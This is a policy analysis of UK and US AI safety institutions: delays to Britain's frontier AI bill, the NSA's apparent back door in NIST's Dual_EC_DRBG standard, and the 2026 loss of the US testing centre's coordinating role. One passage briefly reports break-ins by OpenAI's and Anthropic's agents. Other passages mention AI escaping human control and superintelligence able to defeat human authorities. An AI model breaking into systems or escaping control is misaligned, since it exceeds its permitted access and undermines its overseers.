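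The frontier AI bill was repeatedly delayed. Ministers had indicated that a draft would be ready at the end of 2024, but none appeared. In February 2025 unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian that there would be no bill before the summer. A consultation due in late autumn 2025 had not begun by March 2026. That month *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, complained that twenty months had produced "no bill, no consultation and very little comment".

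In August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that binding rules were possible if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But the government's 7 September update on AI listed no frontier bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill to deal with threats to human rights. A law firm's September note, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, reported no movement under Burnham.

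In the absence of a government bill on frontier AI, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a much more drastic one in September. Drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, it would ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines this as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get around the human authorities responsible. Such bills rarely become law without government support, which this one lacked.

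The government put its own plans into a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords when Narayan announced the amendments in October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they would cover AI systems that escape human control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in ITPro that the duty to report might fall only on the operators of essential services harmed by an AI system, and not on the companies that built it. The advance extracts from Burnham's appearance before MPs on 30 November, published in Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), did not mention a frontier AI bill.

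### Why ministers held back

Relations with Washington are the most commonly reported reason. The Guardian's anonymous sources said ministers were delaying to please the Trump administration. Jackson reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked the science minister whether American criticism of European regulation explained the missing bill. The lawyer Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, also suspected a "Washington effect". This evidence is suggestive but does not establish the reason.

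The government's growth policy could explain much of the delay, even without pressure from abroad. Ministers saw AI as a source of economic growth and wanted Britain to attract more AI investment and start-ups than any other European country. Kyle's department was responsible for encouraging the companies its bill would have regulated.

A dispute over copyright probably made the government more reluctant to introduce an AI bill. The Lords and Commons had sent an earlier data bill back and forth because they disagreed about AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and an AI bill would have let peers reopen that argument. This explanation is an inference from what happened to the data bill.

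UK AISI had more to gain from the bill than almost anyone, but it does not appear in these accounts of the delay. It may have argued for the bill in private, since it could hardly oppose its own secretary of state in public.

### Did the testing power pass because it was about children?

The testing power had several advantages over the frontier bill. The department that wanted fewer abuse images, the Home Office, also controls the criminal law. Lawyers could identify the obstacle and remove it with a defence to listed offences. A frontier bill would have had to specify which models it covered, what tests they must pass, who would enforce the rules and with what penalties. The testing power cost companies nothing unless they chose to use it, and it could be added to a bill already before Parliament.

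But the two proposals differ in all these ways at once, and also in their subject. Few politicians want to be seen opposing a measure against child abuse, and that alone might explain why the testing power passed.

A better comparison is with another child protection measure proposed for the same bill. Baroness Kidron wanted online services, including AI services, to assess whether people could use them to create child abuse material and to report the results to Ofcom or the National Crime Agency (Parallel Parliament). A later version, in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have given providers regulated under the Online Safety Act two working days to report any risk they found. The section of the Act that she wanted to amend contains no such duty. A child protection aim was therefore not enough to get every proposal passed. Hers would have created work and legal risk for a great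 many companies, and it did not come from the government.

Cost was not decisive either. In February 2026 the government announced another amendment to the bill, which would require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint. Companies that failed to do so could be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*. In March ministers sought powers to bring AI chatbots under online safety law. People had used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children, and Ofcom had admitted that it lacked the power to deal with it. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) quotes a former Ofcom official as saying that the government was "under a huge amount of pressure"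 to deliver before local elections.

These measures also count against a simple version of the Washington explanation, because ministers were willing to impose burdens on American technology companies once the public was angry enough and the harm was easy to describe.

Parliament would very probably have passed some kind of testing power without UK AISI, since a narrower one was already in the bill before the November amendment. The institute may have changed the power's scope, and it may yet change the safeguards, which outsiders can judge only when the regulations appear. The frontier bill had lacked a scandal to prompt it until the summer of 2026, when the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents came to light. By the end of November, the break-ins had led to a committee's call for legislation, a backbencher's bill and some proposed amendments on cyber security, but no government bill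 on the companies that build the models.

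## The US standards agency and the National Security Agency on encryption, 1987 to 2016

NIST now houses the US centre. Unlike UK AISI, it has had statutory authority for its computer security work since 1988, and federal agencies must follow its encryption standards. Yet in 2006 it published an NSA-designed method for generating random numbers, which very probably gave the NSA a secret way to read messages protected with it.

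The NSA helps to protect American computer systems, but it also intercepts and decodes other people's communications, and these two jobs can conflict. NIST had good reason to ask for the NSA's advice on encryption, because the NSA employs more cryptographers than any other organisation. It also had good reason to be wary of that advice, because weaker encryption would make the NSA's interception work easier.

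### The Computer Security Act and the 1989 agreement

In 1984 the Reagan administration issued a directive that made the director of the NSA responsible for the security of all the government's information systems. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive, which removed the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, from that work. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes the memo, which the privacy group obtained under freedom of information law.

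Congress reversed this arrangement in the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which gave the bureau responsibility for standards to protect sensitive but unclassified information on federal computers. Military and classified systems remained outside its authority. The bureau had to coordinate with the NSA but needed to use the NSA's technical guidelines only where it judged them suitable. The commerce secretary could make the standards compulsory. Only the president could overrule them, and he had to notify two congressional committees if he did.

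The NSA thus had something close to a right to be consulted, while the civilian agency made the decision. For most AI safety bodies the roles are reversed, and the defence or intelligence agency decides.

In March 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement on how to carry out the Act. They set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to check that planned security techniques were consistent with national security before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and from there it could go to the president through the National Security Council. Neither agency could act on a disputed issue until it was resolved.

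In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee on behalf of Congress's audit office that the agreement between the two agencies appeared to give the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended. Under the Act, a standard went ahead unless the president stopped it, but the agreement let the NSA hold up a project by objecting, and the Commerce Department might then need the president's support to proceed.

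NIST read the clause more narrowly. It held that the clause covered proposals for new research and gave the working group no power to approve standards. Its acting director, Raymond Kammer, said the agreement "provides a structure for discussions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Socolar answered that the NSA could cause significant delay even under this reading, but acknowledged that the agreement did not legally bind the commerce secretary, who might still exercise firm control.

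A public dispute followed in the early 1990s over the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government decrypt them under a court order. NIST and another agency each held part of the master keys. NIST also issued a standard for the system, although the encryption method was secret. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, Steve Lipner of Microsoft recalls that companies and some members of Congress strongly opposed the scheme, which had ended by the early 2000s. They could fight it because the government had announced that it would hold the keys.

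### How the back door worked

Computers make encryption keys from numbers that are supposed to look random. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can work out the key without breaking the cipher. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four methods for generating such numbers in the standard that NIST published in June 2006. NIST cryptographer John Kelsey records in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that the NSA supplied two of the four, including Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST supplied the other two.

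The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve. This is easy to do, but working backwards from the new point to the number is too hard to be practical. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. In simplified form, each round has two steps:

- **Output:** multiply Q by *s*, take the first coordinate of the resulting point, drop 16 bits and release the rest.
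- **Update:** multiply P by *s* and take the first coordinate as the next state.

Now suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Then:

*s*P = *s*(*d*Q) = *d*(*s*Q)

The output reveals all but 16 bits of the first coordinate of *s*Q. The attacker tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, works out the point for each and multiplies it by *d*. One of the results is *s*P, which gives the next state, and the attacker identifies it by checking the candidates against the next piece of output. The attacker can then compute everything the generator will produce, including secret keys. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a history by researchers who studied the case, says that 32 bytes of output are enough. Some security protocols send that many random bytes unencrypted.

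Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual* that, for the curves in the standard, there is always a number *d* that gives P when multiplied by Q. Outsiders who see only P and Q have no practical way to find *d*, but whoever creates the points can choose *d* first and use it to calculate P from Q. A back door was therefore possible, and whether there was one depends on how the NSA chose the points.

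### The warnings that NIST received

NIST staff asked the company Cygnacom about the origin of the points in October 2004. The answer was that the "NSA had told not to talk about it", according to the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, who also contributed to the 2014 review.

The following year, members of X9, a standards committee for the financial industry, discussed the possible back door. X9 was drafting a parallel standard with NIST and the NSA. Certicom had also applied for a patent that described the back door. Project Bullrun concludes from the patent filings that the NSA knew of the problem by 2005.

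NIST and X9 responded by adding a procedure for users to generate their own points and show that they had chosen them at random. But the standard still recommended the NSA's points, and a product had to include them to pass NIST's validation tests. Kelsey said in 2015 that nobody seemed to have ever used the procedure.

In 2006 researchers found a second fault, a slight statistical bias in the output that broke NIST's requirements for such generators. Discarding more bits would have fixed it, but the NSA said this was unnecessary and NIST accepted that. The fix would also have made the back door impractical, because each extra missing bit doubles the number of values an attacker has to try. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the review, suggested that this might be why the NSA argued against it.

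Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, made the danger widely known in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in Wired that the method might contain an NSA back door. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the method.

### Why NIST deferred

NIST staff later told the reviewers they had kept the method because the Pentagon was already using it and because they thought a back door was unlikely. One said NIST had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether a standard ought to include a method that could have one.

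The NSA wanted devices that already used the method to qualify for NIST's validation. Preneel thought this was a very weak argument. A phone and a bank's server must use the same cipher to communicate, but each can generate its random numbers in its own way. NIST could therefore have allowed other points without breaking existing products. NIST could also have chosen new points in public, which Felten said would have been easy.

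Lack of expertise better explains NIST's decision. Nobody on its staff at the time specialised in elliptic curves. Its cryptographers had too little time and concentrated on the parts of the standard they knew best, relying on the NSA for the rest. It also helped the NSA that the method had a champion on the X9 editing committee, which tended to dismiss outside criticism.

The NIST case is clearer evidence of influence than anything in the public record on UK AISI and the Ministry of Defence, because the NIST officials who made the decision explained why they had gone along with the NSA, although they did so eight years later and from incomplete records. In this case, however, the intelligence agency influenced the civilian body. NIST had the legal authority to refuse the method but lacked the experts to judge the NSA's assurances independently. An AI safety body with strong legal powers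 could make the same mistake if only an intelligence agency could interpret its most sensitive tests.

The 1989 agreement probably mattered less than its critics had feared. It was still in force in 2006, but the reviewers' accounts do not mention the NSA using the agreement's appeal procedure over Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA had little need to appeal, since NIST was already accepting its advice. When the agencies revised the agreement in 2010, they kept the early review clause but removed its 60-day appeal and bar on action.

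### The disclosures of 2013 and the outside review

In September 2013 the New York Times reported on memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Dual EC DRBG*, the newspaper concluded that the standard contained a back door and said the NSA had eventually become the standard's sole editor. Another leaked document described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems".

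NIST said it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". By 10 September 2013 it had advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that on 19 September the security company RSA warned developers against using the generator, which was the default in its own BSAFE software. NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft standard in April 2014. More than 50 products or components that had passed NIST's validation tests included it, although NIST cautioned that this did not mean many people used it.

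NIST's advisory committee brought in seven outside experts to find out what had gone wrong. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door, and Ron Rivest of MIT thought it almost certain, but Lipner saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt by either agency. The evidence is indirect, but the leaked programme, the unexplained points and the NSA's resistance to a simple fix all fit Felten's view.

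The experts were less certain about NIST's part. Felten believed that its staff had acted in good faith. Preneel called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit or its staff had been pressured. The experts had mostly seen NIST's own reconstruction of events, because the original correspondence was still under legal review. The NSA was checking its correspondence with NIST before release, and sent nobody to the experts' main meeting. The experts still praised NIST's staff for answering questions openly, and Vint Cerf of Google thought the staff had probably been too hard on themselves.

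In July 2014 the advisory committee concluded that NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". It told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to review the requirement in a 2002 federal information security law that it consult the NSA. Preneel wanted Congress to drop that requirement. Rivest described NIST's in-house expertise as "just a handful of cryptographers" and proposed a team of about 40.

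The experts disagreed about what NIST should do when it could not settle a dispute with the NSA. Lipner wanted NIST to appeal to the White House, where officials could weigh intelligence needs against trade and the country's reputation. Ellen Richey of Visa advised against appealing to higher officials unless everyone involved shared NIST's commitment to technical merit. Her caution seems justified, because an appeal through the National Security Council would put a question about sound encryption before officials who also want good intelligence.

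### What the NSA's advice was worth

Refusing to work with the NSA would have deprived NIST of useful expertise. In the 1970s it consulted the agency on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on an IBM design. The NSA changed the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data, without saying why, and cryptographers suspected sabotage. Years later, academic researchers discovered a powerful way to attack such ciphers and found that the changed tables protected DES against it.

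The NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which did weaken the cipher. Felten writes that the key went from 64 bits in the initial proposal to 56 in the final version, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. He knew of no technical reason for the cut. Lipner, who compares the 56 bits with the 128 of IBM's original cipher, says a shorter key made the chips of the time easier to build. The public got no explanation for this change or for the agency's other change, which had strengthened the standard.

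NSA advice was safer to use when the process was open and NIST had its own expertise. After 2001, on the NSA's recommendation, NIST proposed RMAC, a method for checking that nobody has altered a message. Outside cryptographers criticised it, and NIST withdrew it and adopted a better design. NIST had its own experts in the branch of cryptography that RMAC belonged to, but not in the one behind Dual_EC_DRBG. Two cases cannot prove that expertise made the difference, particularly as the NSA may have cared less about RMAC, but they fit the reviewers' diagnosis.

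### The repair

In February 2015 NIST told its advisory committee that it had drafted a seven-step procedure for developing, reviewing and retiring standards, with public involvement at each step. It would disclose all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless a law prevented this. It also put an extra $6 million into cryptographic work, promised to revise its agreement with the NSA and proposed withdrawing the old Clipper standard. NIST published the final procedures in 2016.

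Kelsey added that NSA staff who helped write a standard would now appear as authors. Some, including those who worked on the 2006 standard, had previously appeared only in the acknowledgements. Any algorithm from the NSA would also need public analysis before NIST could adopt it.

There is some evidence that the repair had an effect. NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG, and by mid-2014 it had an elliptic curve specialist on its staff. It also began to reconsider the older elliptic curves it recommended for digital signatures, which the NSA had generated too. It knew of no successful attack on these curves but planned a public workshop on them for June 2015. The best evidence for open procedures comes from the earlier international competitions through which NIST chose its main cipher, AES, and later a standard called SHA-3. The reviewers held these competitions up as models.

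No similar back door has come to light since, but that is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NIST kept this one in its standard for seven years. Open comment had worked in 2006 and 2007, in that outsiders found and reported both faults, but NIST failed to act on their reports. Publishing comments makes them harder to ignore, but the new appeals process covers only whether NIST followed its procedures, so critics cannot use it to challenge a bad algorithm. Hiring was probably the more important reform. Kelsey said of the procedural changes that "mostly they're not enough", and put more faith in independent expertise, a different culture at NIST and a different relationship with the NSA. The most convincing evidence of these changes would be a published case in which the NSA pressed for a feature and NIST refused it, with reasons.

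## The US testing centre gains a coordinating role and loses it

NIST's AI centre acquired a coordinating role after 2024 but lost most of it between April and November 2026. The role depended on documents that a president or a commerce secretary could replace, because the centre has never had the statutory protection that NIST's work on encryption has.

### The government's contact with the companies

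In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that made the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, the government's main contact for companies that develop advanced models. The memorandum left nuclear, cyber and other secret testing to the agencies that already had the knowledge. The centre and these agencies needed each other. A civilian tester can ask a model how to design a nuclear weapon, but only someone with classified knowledge can tell whether the answer would work. Weapons laboratories have that knowledge, but they need a model that will answer the question.

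A month later, the centre set up TRAINS, which brought the two sides together. Its first members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and that department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. NIST said the members would develop new tests, assess risks jointly and hold red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. Their subjects included chemical and biological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

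The centre chaired the taskforce, but its members had agreed only to collaborate and to lend their expertise and equipment. As chair, it could propose a test and circulate the results, but it could not make the NSA run the test or share its findings.

The centre kept its coordinating role after the change of president. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and designated it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. TRAINS kept growing, and in May 2026 NIST counted more than ten agencies in it, without naming the newcomers or indicating how active they were.

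### What the testing agreements were worth

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as building on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since Biden's presidency.

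By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can learn much more from these versions, because an ordinary commercial model may refuse to help with a cyberattack whether or not it could carry one out. Security agencies want to measure a model's full abilities because a spy who stole it, or a criminal who got past its safeguards, could use them.

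The agreements also supported testing in classified settings and allowed evaluators from across government to take part. A weapons specialist could therefore test a model with classified questions.

This access gave other agencies a reason to work with the centre, and so did its staff. Transformer describes the staff as small but widely thought to include some of the best technical people in Washington. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But the companies gave access voluntarily, and they could give it to another agency if the president preferred. NIST's announcements also don't mention any decision that a member of TRAINS changed because of a shared test. The announcements are good evidence that other agencies wanted the centre's access and expertise, but not that those agencies took its advice.

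### The spring of 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, and Chris Fall replaced him. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over a contract, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Some officials thought the same, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times.

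At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, who coordinated cyber policy across government as national cyber director. The only source for this is an unnamed senior Commerce Department official quoted by The Information, whose report Reuters relayed in October. If the official was right, the centre's own department had offered the White House a share in running it before most of the later changes.

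Also in April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that UK AISI tested. According to a note on Mondaq, Mythos and a cyber system from OpenAI reshaped the administration's approach to AI. Security officials now wanted to examine such models before release, while others in the administration feared that reviews would hold back American companies.

The Commerce Department took down the 5 May announcement later that month, removing the section on the agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reports. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security.

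Trump was due to sign that order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. He cancelled after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, lobbied against it overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

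Twelve days later he signed the order. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The draft had let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The draft also had the lead agencies consult NIST's director directly, while the signed order has them consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director.

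The lobbying therefore shortened the review, but there is no sign that it affected which agencies would carry it out. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and Vice President Vance's former lawyer, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay and "lost the war".

### What the order of 2 June gave the NSA

The order creates a review in which the lead agencies write classified tests of a model's cyber skills and set a threshold. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who will receive it before everyone else. These steps are voluntary for developers, and the order rules out any licence or permit for releasing a model.

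The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who leads or decides | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |
| Classified tests and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National cyber director, the president's science adviser, NIST through the commerce secretary |
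| Decision that a model is "covered" | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA, other Pentagon representatives as appropriate |

NIST has a right to be consulted on the design of the tests, but it is not on the list of officials whom the NSA director must consult about a particular model. The order does not mention the centre. NIST's right to be consulted is also weak, because under a closing clause the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and the lead agencies do not have to give NIST reasons if they ignore it.

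Under the Computer Security Act of 1987, NIST set standards for civilian computers and the NSA advised it. Trump's order reversed these roles for the cyber testing of AI models.

This arrangement is defensible. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it knows which skills would make a model dangerous, and some of that knowledge has to stay secret. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves the centre free to test for biological or chemical risks. But outsiders cannot check a classified test, and they have some reason to want to. Outside cryptographers were able to find the possible back door in NIST's random number generator because NIST had published the method.

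The order probably did the centre more harm by giving companies another way to share their models with the government. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury now led a framework for early access, so they no longer needed to get it through the centre. Participation may also be close to compulsory in practice, according to the Mondaq note, because a developer that stays out risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny from national security officials.

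Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". Both could be right, since an order can place few demands on companies and still transfer influence from a civilian agency to the NSA.

### The June memorandum and the halt to public reports

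In the same week, the White House published a new national security memorandum. According to the Wall Street Journal, its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the centre. A section on threats would naturally focus on security officials, and leaving the centre out does not end its role. But neither of Trump's June documents renewed the presidential mandate to deal with the companies that Biden's memorandum had given the centre.

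Citing people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported a week after the order that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The centre could still test models and coordinate with other agencies. According to those people, some administration officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing, and others saw the halt as a sign that he and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Anonymous sources often have a side in disputes between offices, so their account of his motives deserves some caution. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the entire administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

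The official reason suggested that the pause would be temporary. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the tests and the framework. That month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press story that still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Carrying out the order does not explain a five-month halt unless the agencies were very late.

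After the halt, the centre could no longer use public pressure as a tactic, and its work became harder to judge. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The centre may have found less, or it may have reported its findings only in confidence. UK AISI could still publish, and on 1 December it released a test of two OpenAI models, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

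Fall resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

### The White House takes over the coordination

The centre got its third name, CAISSI, when the government as a whole switched to the term "super intelligence", so the new name does not indicate that the centre had gained or lost standing.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, affected the centre more, because TRAINS had been doing part of the Force's coordinating job since 2024. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Trump and the press have named the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office among its members, but nobody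 from NIST or the centre.

CISA is also missing from the Force, although it helped lead the work under the June order. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts think its absence could hinder the Force's work with the operators of power grids and other infrastructure. The Force's known members are mostly political appointees with broad responsibilities, and they include neither the centre nor CISA, the two civilian bodies with the most relevant technical staff.

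The Wall Street Journal reported that the Force had 120 days to assess AI's risks and capabilities and to recommend what part the federal government should play in oversight, according to *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. If the 120 days began in early October, the recommendations are due around the end of January 2027. They could give the centre a new role or confirm that it has none. Meanwhile, other departments have started to organise themselves around the Force. The Justice Department's AI task force is to be that department's main point of contact with it, according to Bracewell.

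News emerged on 12 October that the White House planned to take in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. The two former officials spoke anonymously when they told the Associated Press in November that the centre now reported informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

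### The cyber director's dismissal

Cairncross lost his own job on 19 November, and accounts of how it happened conflict. According to Newsweek's *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026), two sources told Axios that he had left amicably, but two White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller, Trump's new chief of staff, had pushed him out. One of the officials said Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job". A person familiar with the change gave the Wall Street Journal the same reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

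The timing suggests other reasons for his departure. Urgent repairs to software flaws found by AI had caused outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. Democrats had also just won control of the Senate, so the White House had only until January to get a successor confirmed without their votes. None of these accounts mentions the centre, so its supporters cannot reasonably claim his departure as a victory.

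Trump nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. A nominee cannot serve as acting director while the Senate considers her, so Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over in the meantime. Davies will advise Clayton, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton now leads the intelligence agencies, the Super Intelligence Force and the cyber director's office. If the October plan for the centre's three officials went ahead, they now report partly to the intelligence chief, although they come from a civilian standards agency.

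In late November the White House said it would reorganise its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and fold the cyber director's office into the new structure. It gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. In the announcement, the White House credited the Force with helping to protect infrastructure and described Gold Eagle, a programme launched in July to find flaws in critical infrastructure and give private companies more access to advanced models. Gold Eagle's tasks closely resemble those in the June order.

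The centre seems to have lost its role less because of Cairncross's ambition than because the administration decided, after Mythos, to treat advanced models as a security matter. The June order dealt with far more than his own position, but the evidence for either explanation is still thin. If Cairncross was the main obstacle, then now that he has left, his successors will probably let the centre publish again and give it a clearer part in testing. If nothing changes, that would suggest the security decision mattered more.

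On 3 December administration officials met the six companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord on AI in September. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January to assess whether they are keeping to the accord. Neither account mentions a role for the centre in these checks, although in May it had announced agreements to test models from two of the six, Google and xAI.

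### Would the centre gain from moving closer to the president?

Critics of the White House arrangement fear that politics will influence decisions on issues from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". An official who reports to the president's staff may hesitate to write that a favoured company's model is dangerous, and outsiders would not notice because no reports are published.

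The opposing argument is that the centre was formally independent but had little influence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but the results had little apparent effect on the decision to block its export. Staff who work close to the people making such decisions can at least answer their questions in time. A White House that relies on the centre might also ask Congress for more money for it.

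Recent events weaken the critics' argument a little. The White House removed the centre's director, had its announcement taken down and stopped its reports while the centre was still firmly inside the Commerce Department. Being in that department gave it hardly any protection, so the new arrangement may mostly formalise control that the White House already had. In Britain, UK AISI moved into the prime minister's own department in July and went on publishing test results, which suggests that a testing body can work close to the head of government and still publish. The head of government's willingness to let the public read the findings mattered more than how close the body was.

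The hoped-for benefits have not appeared either. The centre's annual allocation had not risen by November, and moving three senior people out of a small organisation could reduce its capacity for testing. A larger budget request in 2027 would support the optimists' view, as would a published assessment that embarrassed an American company, although the latter seems much less likely.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen?

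Reports of the centre's budget differ because they count different things. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, which is the money Congress allocates. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026. It adds a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, which the centre is spending over two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

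The two reports imply similar budgets for UK AISI, although they give different ratios. The Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million (eight times $10 million). Transformer writes that the British institute has almost six times as much as the US centre, which implies almost $90 million (six times $15 million). UK AISI's £66 million falls between these figures at an exchange rate of about $1.30 to the pound.

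The larger figure is closer to what the centre can spend now, but the lower one is a better guide to its future budget because the loan covers only two years. Either way, the centre is underfunded for its job, and Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

### Who defended the centre

OpenAI was the centre's most prominent defender. In June the company published a policy blueprint that called for more resources and responsibilities for the centre. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests and had good relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI and others also made the case privately to administration officials, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

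The company had its own reasons, since it already knew the centre's testers and the June order meant that security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release. Sacks, a venture capitalist, instead warned that overzealous testing could hinder innovation whoever ran it.

Outside experts mostly argued that the centre was too small and too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that because the leading laboratories are American, the United States should be able to do the kind of work UK AISI does.

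Members of the House Science Committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's existing tasks into law. Those tasks include managing the voluntary agreements with developers, testing foreign models and coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. The bill would also raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million, the most that the appropriations committee's ceiling allowed. That figure is a limit on spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. The bill calls for a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST, either to join another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within the department.

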